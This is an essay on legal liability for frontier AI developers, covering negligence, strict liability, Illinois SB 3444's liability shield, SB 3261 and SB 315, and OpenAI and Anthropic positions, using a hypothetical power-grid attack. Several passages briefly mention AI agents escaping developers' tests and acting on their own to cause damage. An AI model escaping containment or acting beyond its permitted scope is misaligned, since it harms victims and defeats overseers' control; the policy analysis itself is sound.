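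The best reply is that a developer can know about a danger without being able to measure it. In an August 2024 letter asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, the trade groups SIIA and CTA (2024) argued that no standards existed for measuring the risk that people would misuse a frontier model. House Science Committee Democrats also objected in a letter that developers lacked standardized evaluations. A developer might run every test it knew of, find nothing and still release a model that later helped an attacker. Its lawyers could then argue that it had foreseen biological misuse in general but not the "particular and foreseeable hazard" that one formulation in California law requires.

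This is a good argument against making developers pay regardless of fault, but a much weaker one for exempting them from liability, because negligence law already protects a developer that took reasonable care. It also doesn't help a developer whose tests revealed the danger.

Liability might also make companies less candid. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to press for milder public warnings, since plaintiffs can use frank ones as evidence. A company might even avoid a test because it feared how the results would look in court. Legislators could reduce that temptation by making important tests mandatory, which would also give jurors a clearer standard of care.

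### Strict liability in autumn 2026

Negligence law has a gap if some AI agents remain dangerous even when their developers take every reasonable precaution, a problem Hawthorne raised in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. Some law professors propose strict liability as the answer. Porcaro, of Duke, compared advanced AI with blasting, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the workers are. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm of Georgetown urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

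In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech, based the case for strict liability on an 1868 English decision. That decision made people who keep something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" answerable for the damage if it does escape. An AI agent that breaks out of a test fits that description well.

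Courts might still refuse to apply the rule. It covers only activities that are not in common usage, so it excludes ordinary chatbots more easily than unreleased models. It has also traditionally concerned physical harm, as Porcaro acknowledged, whereas Hugging Face lost data. Courts usually refuse to apply the rule to sellers, but that may not help OpenAI, which was using its own model in July. The rule therefore fits an escape from a developer's own test much better than a criminal's misuse of a released model.

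Legislators have mostly proposed other standards. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call reported that Hawley described it as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so on its own that standard would help fewer victims than strict liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

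Ohm's proposal was also limited. LaCasse reported that it would impose strict liability on developers and deployers for serious physical injuries or deaths tied to an AI-related cyber incident. In the grid example, people with serious injuries could recover damages without proving that the developer was careless, but the factory owners could not use that rule to recover the cost of wrecked machinery.

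Kahn raised three objections to strict liability. Like negligence, it might fail to deter a company that doubts the danger or could not pay for the harm. It could also curtail open-weight AI, a greater threat than under negligence because careful testing before publication would be no defense. Finally, it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The objection about customers' markets is that strict liability could push developers into them. Suppose a small software company builds a hospital system on a developer's model and installs it badly, so that patients die. If strict liability covered downstream errors, the developer might have to pay for them. The developer could require the software company to reimburse it, but a small company could not afford to after a catastrophe. The developer might decide it was safer to sell hospital software itself, and the software company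 would then have to compete with its own supplier. Legislators could avoid this problem, and the one with open-weight models, by applying strict liability only to agents that developers run themselves, but the rule would then not cover the attack on the power grid.

Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September hearing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar," but did not address liability. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a White House commitment that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely." President Trump called the commitment "morally binding," but that does not entitle victims to compensation.

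David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has treated existing liability law as an alternative to regulation. That September, he told AI companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Liability law would be a much weaker alternative if Congress adopted the White House's March framework, because people harmed by a criminal's misuse of AI could lose the right to sue the developer under state law.

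## Proposals to protect developers from liability

A liability shield is a law that frees a company from liability for certain harms if the company meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. Of the five companies, OpenAI has come closest to asking for one. In 2025, it asked the federal government for "liability protections". In April 2026, it backed an Illinois bill that contained a shield, but it disowned the shield a month later.

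### What OpenAI said before 2026

At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, senators questioned Sam Altman about lawsuits. Several regretted Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Dick Durbin reminded Altman that Altman had agreed, on a podcast, that Section 230 does not cover generative AI and that developers should not have full immunity. Altman answered that a very new technology needed a new framework. He said companies like OpenAI bore a lot of responsibility for their tools, but so did users and the businesses that build on them.

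Senator Lindsey Graham asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman whether the company claimed any legal protection like Section 230. Altman replied, "I don't think we're saying anything like that." Gizmodo's *Altman Asks Lawmakers If ChatGPT Users Can Sue Him* reports that when Senator Hawley proposed a federal right to sue AI companies, Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" He thought existing laws already allowed such suits but agreed that clearer laws would be good.

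Altman disclaimed immunity but did not say what liability rule should apply. IBM's witness at the same hearing said liability should depend on reasonable care. Altman was much more definite about regulation to prevent harm. He wanted developers to need a license and agreed that an agency should be able to revoke it.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener on August 21, 2024, to oppose SB 1047. It did not mention liability, which Anthropic listed among the bill's benefits in a letter to Governor Newsom dated the same day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He would have left problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. The letter is evidence that OpenAI opposed state regulation of catastrophic risks, but not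 that it objected to paying damages.

In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for the AI Action Plan. OpenAI suggested that companies could voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, review their models. In return, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, they would get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff."

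A developer exempt from state safety rules can still be sued. In the power grid example, preemption could spare the developer a $1 million state penalty for skipping its test, but the victims could still sue for $2 billion. The word "including" suggests that OpenAI wanted something besides preemption, but Lehane's explanation concerned only state regulation.

Even so, preemption can block victims' lawsuits as well as state regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also barred a patient's negligence claims over a device the Food and Drug Administration had approved. A developer whose model had passed a federal review would probably make the same argument. The device's review was mandatory and rigorous, whereas OpenAI proposed a voluntary one. Congress would have to write the law carefully if it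 wanted to preserve victims' claims.

### Altman on the insurer of last resort

In autumn 2025, Altman said on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast that he expected the federal government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort, but did not expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear power. The remark attracted attention that November because OpenAI's chief financial officer had just suggested a government backstop for a different purpose, financing AI infrastructure.

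Altman then explained on X that he had been talking about catastrophes, such as a rogue actor using AI in a cyberattack that disrupts critical infrastructure. Such an attack might do harm on a scale only the government could deal with. He said the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies, and that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

In these remarks, Altman was predicting what the government would have to do after a disaster too big for anyone else to handle. He did not ask for a backstop, which would commit public money in advance, or for a cap on what a developer owes. In the grid example, the developer could pay the full $2 billion, and nothing he said implies that taxpayers should pay it instead.

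Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objects to adopting the nuclear model's government backstop without its regulation. He told Politico that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no such consensus about AI, according to PPC Land (2026). Covering the largest AI losses without comparable regulation, Weil said, "would be like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks." Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks. That could be useful even if, as Anthropic has warned investors, insurers could not cover all the losses from a catastrophe.

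### What SB 3444 would have protected

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI." It would have applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million in computing.

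The shield covered "critical harm," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

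A developer would have had to meet two conditions to avoid liability:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety plan and followed it before releasing the model, and at release it published a report summarizing its risk assessments.

The plan had to cover subjects such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. Developers could redact trade secrets, and they could skip the documents for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee that its capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model they had already evaluated.

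The bill included no fines or audits. A developer that published nothing would have lost the shield and been subject to ordinary tort law. Victims would therefore have been the main enforcers of the conditions, since they could try to prove in court that the developer had departed from its plan. With billions of dollars at stake, the threat of such lawsuits could be a strong incentive to follow the plan, but it would give the developer no reason to write a demanding one.

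A developer with a similar safety plan would also count as having met the requirements if it agreed to the European Union's safety and security rules for AI models or let a federal agency evaluate its models. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework would count as complying with the Illinois act too. Large developers that already complied with California's SB 53 might therefore have gained protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

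### The shield and the power grid

The shield would not have protected the developer in the original power grid example. The $2 billion loss was large enough, but the bill did not cover the way it happened. Criminals directed the attack, so there was human intervention, and they used none of the listed weapons.

If an AI agent instead attacked the grid on its own, the bill would cover the harm, but the developer would fail the second condition because it had skipped a test in its safety plan. It might still claim protection if it had an agreement with a federal agency, because such an agreement counted as compliance under the bill. A court would have to decide whether the agreement excused the developer for breaking its own plan.

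The table assumes that the developer has no such agreement, that the victims can prove negligence and collect from the developer, and that fewer than 100 people die or are seriously injured. All the losses are property damage.

| Attack | Developer's conduct | Shield applies | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, directed by criminals | Followed a weak plan | No | $2 billion |
| $2 billion, by the model alone | Skipped a test in its plan | No | $2 billion |
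| $2 billion, by the model alone | Followed its plan but recklessly ignored a warning | No | $2 billion |
| $2 billion, by the model alone | Followed a weak plan | Yes | $0 |
| $1.1 billion, by the model alone | Followed a weak plan | Yes | $0 |
| $900 million, by the model alone | Followed a weak plan | No | $900 million |

The first and fourth rows differ only in whether people directed the attack. The developer pays when criminals direct it, even though the criminals share the blame, but pays nothing when the model acts alone, even though there may be nobody else to sue. The developer therefore gets more protection when no user is in control, which is the reverse of what Google's principle of control would suggest.

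The last two rows show that a developer could be liable for $900 million in damage but protected from liability for $1.1 billion. The threshold would also distort the trial, because the developer would want to prove that the damage was above it and the victims would want to prove that it was below. If $150 million of the $1.1 billion turned out to be lost sales rather than property damage, the remaining $950 million would fall below the threshold and the victims might recover it.

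Bills like SB 53 use a threshold of harm to single out the worst risks for extra precautions, whereas SB 3444 used one to decide when a careless company would not have to pay. A $1 billion cap on liability would at least avoid a sudden drop in what the developer owes, since it would owe $900 million after an attack that caused $900 million in damage and $1 billion after one that caused $1 billion or more.

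An Illinois law might not have protected a developer in other states. If a power grid in Ohio were damaged, the victims could try to sue there, and the court might apply Ohio's tort law.

### The arguments for and against the bill

OpenAI's stated reasons had little to do with damages. According to PPC Land, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified that the country needed to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," and that state laws could help if they moved toward a federal system. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Both are arguments for consistent safety rules, which a legislature could adopt without shielding developers from liability.

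A better argument for the shield is that jurors might judge a developer too harshly after a catastrophe. Knowing how the disaster happened, they might think an obscure danger should have been obvious. The shield would reassure a developer that had done everything it promised, but it would also protect one whose promises were inadequate. A careful developer also already has a defense under negligence law.

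Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). "All" is an exaggeration, because developers would have remained liable for reckless and intentional harm and for any harm below the bill's threshold. But the bill would have removed liability for negligence above that threshold, and negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to developers today.

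Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low" for developers. Lior said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when its activities are highly dangerous, and that it would be very hard to prove a developer caused harm intentionally. The first point describes strict liability, which probably does not apply to frontier developers now. But the bill would still be more lenient than negligence law, because victims would have to prove at least recklessness. They might be able to do so with an engineer's warning to the chief executive, but a company that never looked for the danger would be much harder to sue.

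Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. He thinks the threat of liability is necessary to make companies worry about such risks. His objection is weaker for disasters that would bankrupt the developer anyway. Liability already gives developers less incentive to prevent those, so the bill's protection would remove less of it.

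Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for each violation.

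Munis wrote that SB 3261 would hold developers liable if their models harmed children, but the bill gives children's families no new right to damages. Instead, it lets the state seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation from large chatbot providers that break its rules. The bill leaves both these families and victims of catastrophic harm to seek damages under ordinary tort law.

SB 3261 also went further than Anthropic had wanted California to go in July 2024. It required developers to have a plan that, if followed, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Illinois could therefore have penalized a developer for a weak plan before anyone was hurt. Anthropic had tried to keep penalties of this kind out of SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 3261 two months before Amodei publicly called for the government to be able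 to block unsafe models.

### How OpenAI changed its position

SB 3444 had poor prospects even in April. Cunningham told Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief for AI developers," according to PPC Land. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, said 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times. On May 22 the bill went back to the Assignments Committee without a vote by the full Senate.

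By then OpenAI had abandoned the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published parts of written testimony that Niedermeyer gave the Illinois Senate in May. "We want to be very clear: we do not support the liability safe harbor," Niedermeyer wrote. She said that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated national approach, that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

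That explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's central provision, and the safety plan and report were conditions for getting it. If a company helps start a bill and testifies for it, we can fairly say it supports the main clause unless it says otherwise. The new position is still good evidence of what OpenAI was willing to defend by May, because OpenAI stated it in written testimony to legislators about a particular clause.

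OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which succeeded SB 3261 and kept its requirement for outside audits. Transformer reported that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had endorsed such audits in a state bill. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, and annual audits are to begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint proposes a federal law that would build on SB 315 and the California and New York laws. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* lists liability among the blueprint's accountability mechanisms and includes the words "No blanket safe harbors." In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety. The blueprint commits to liability more clearly than the March 2025 proposal did, but "blanket" leaves room for a narrower safe harbor. The effect on victims would again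 depend on whether the preemption clause covered state tort claims.

### Bessent's claim about a liability exemption

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability. Amodei's essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, prompted reports of a waiver, but the waiver concerned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If rival developers agreed to delay their most powerful models, the government or their customers might sue them for restricting competition. An antitrust waiver would remove that risk.

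An antitrust waiver would not affect the damages developers owe to victims of a catastrophe. Suppose developers used the waiver to agree that each would test its models for the ability to attack infrastructure. If one of them skipped the test and its model helped bring down the power grid, the victims could still sue it for damages. The agreement might help their case, because it would be evidence of what the industry considered reasonable care. A liability shield would protect the developers from the victims' lawsuits but not from antitrust suits.

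Bessent's claim has more support in earlier statements by OpenAI and Google. OpenAI requested "liability protections" in March 2025 and backed SB 3444 in April 2026, although it disowned the bill's liability shield four months before Bessent spoke. Google argued in 2025 that developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. The claim conflicts with Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 and with its June 2026 framework, in which the company rejected immunity from state liability. The Trump administration had itself proposed a partial exemption for third parties' unlawful use of models in the White House's March framework.
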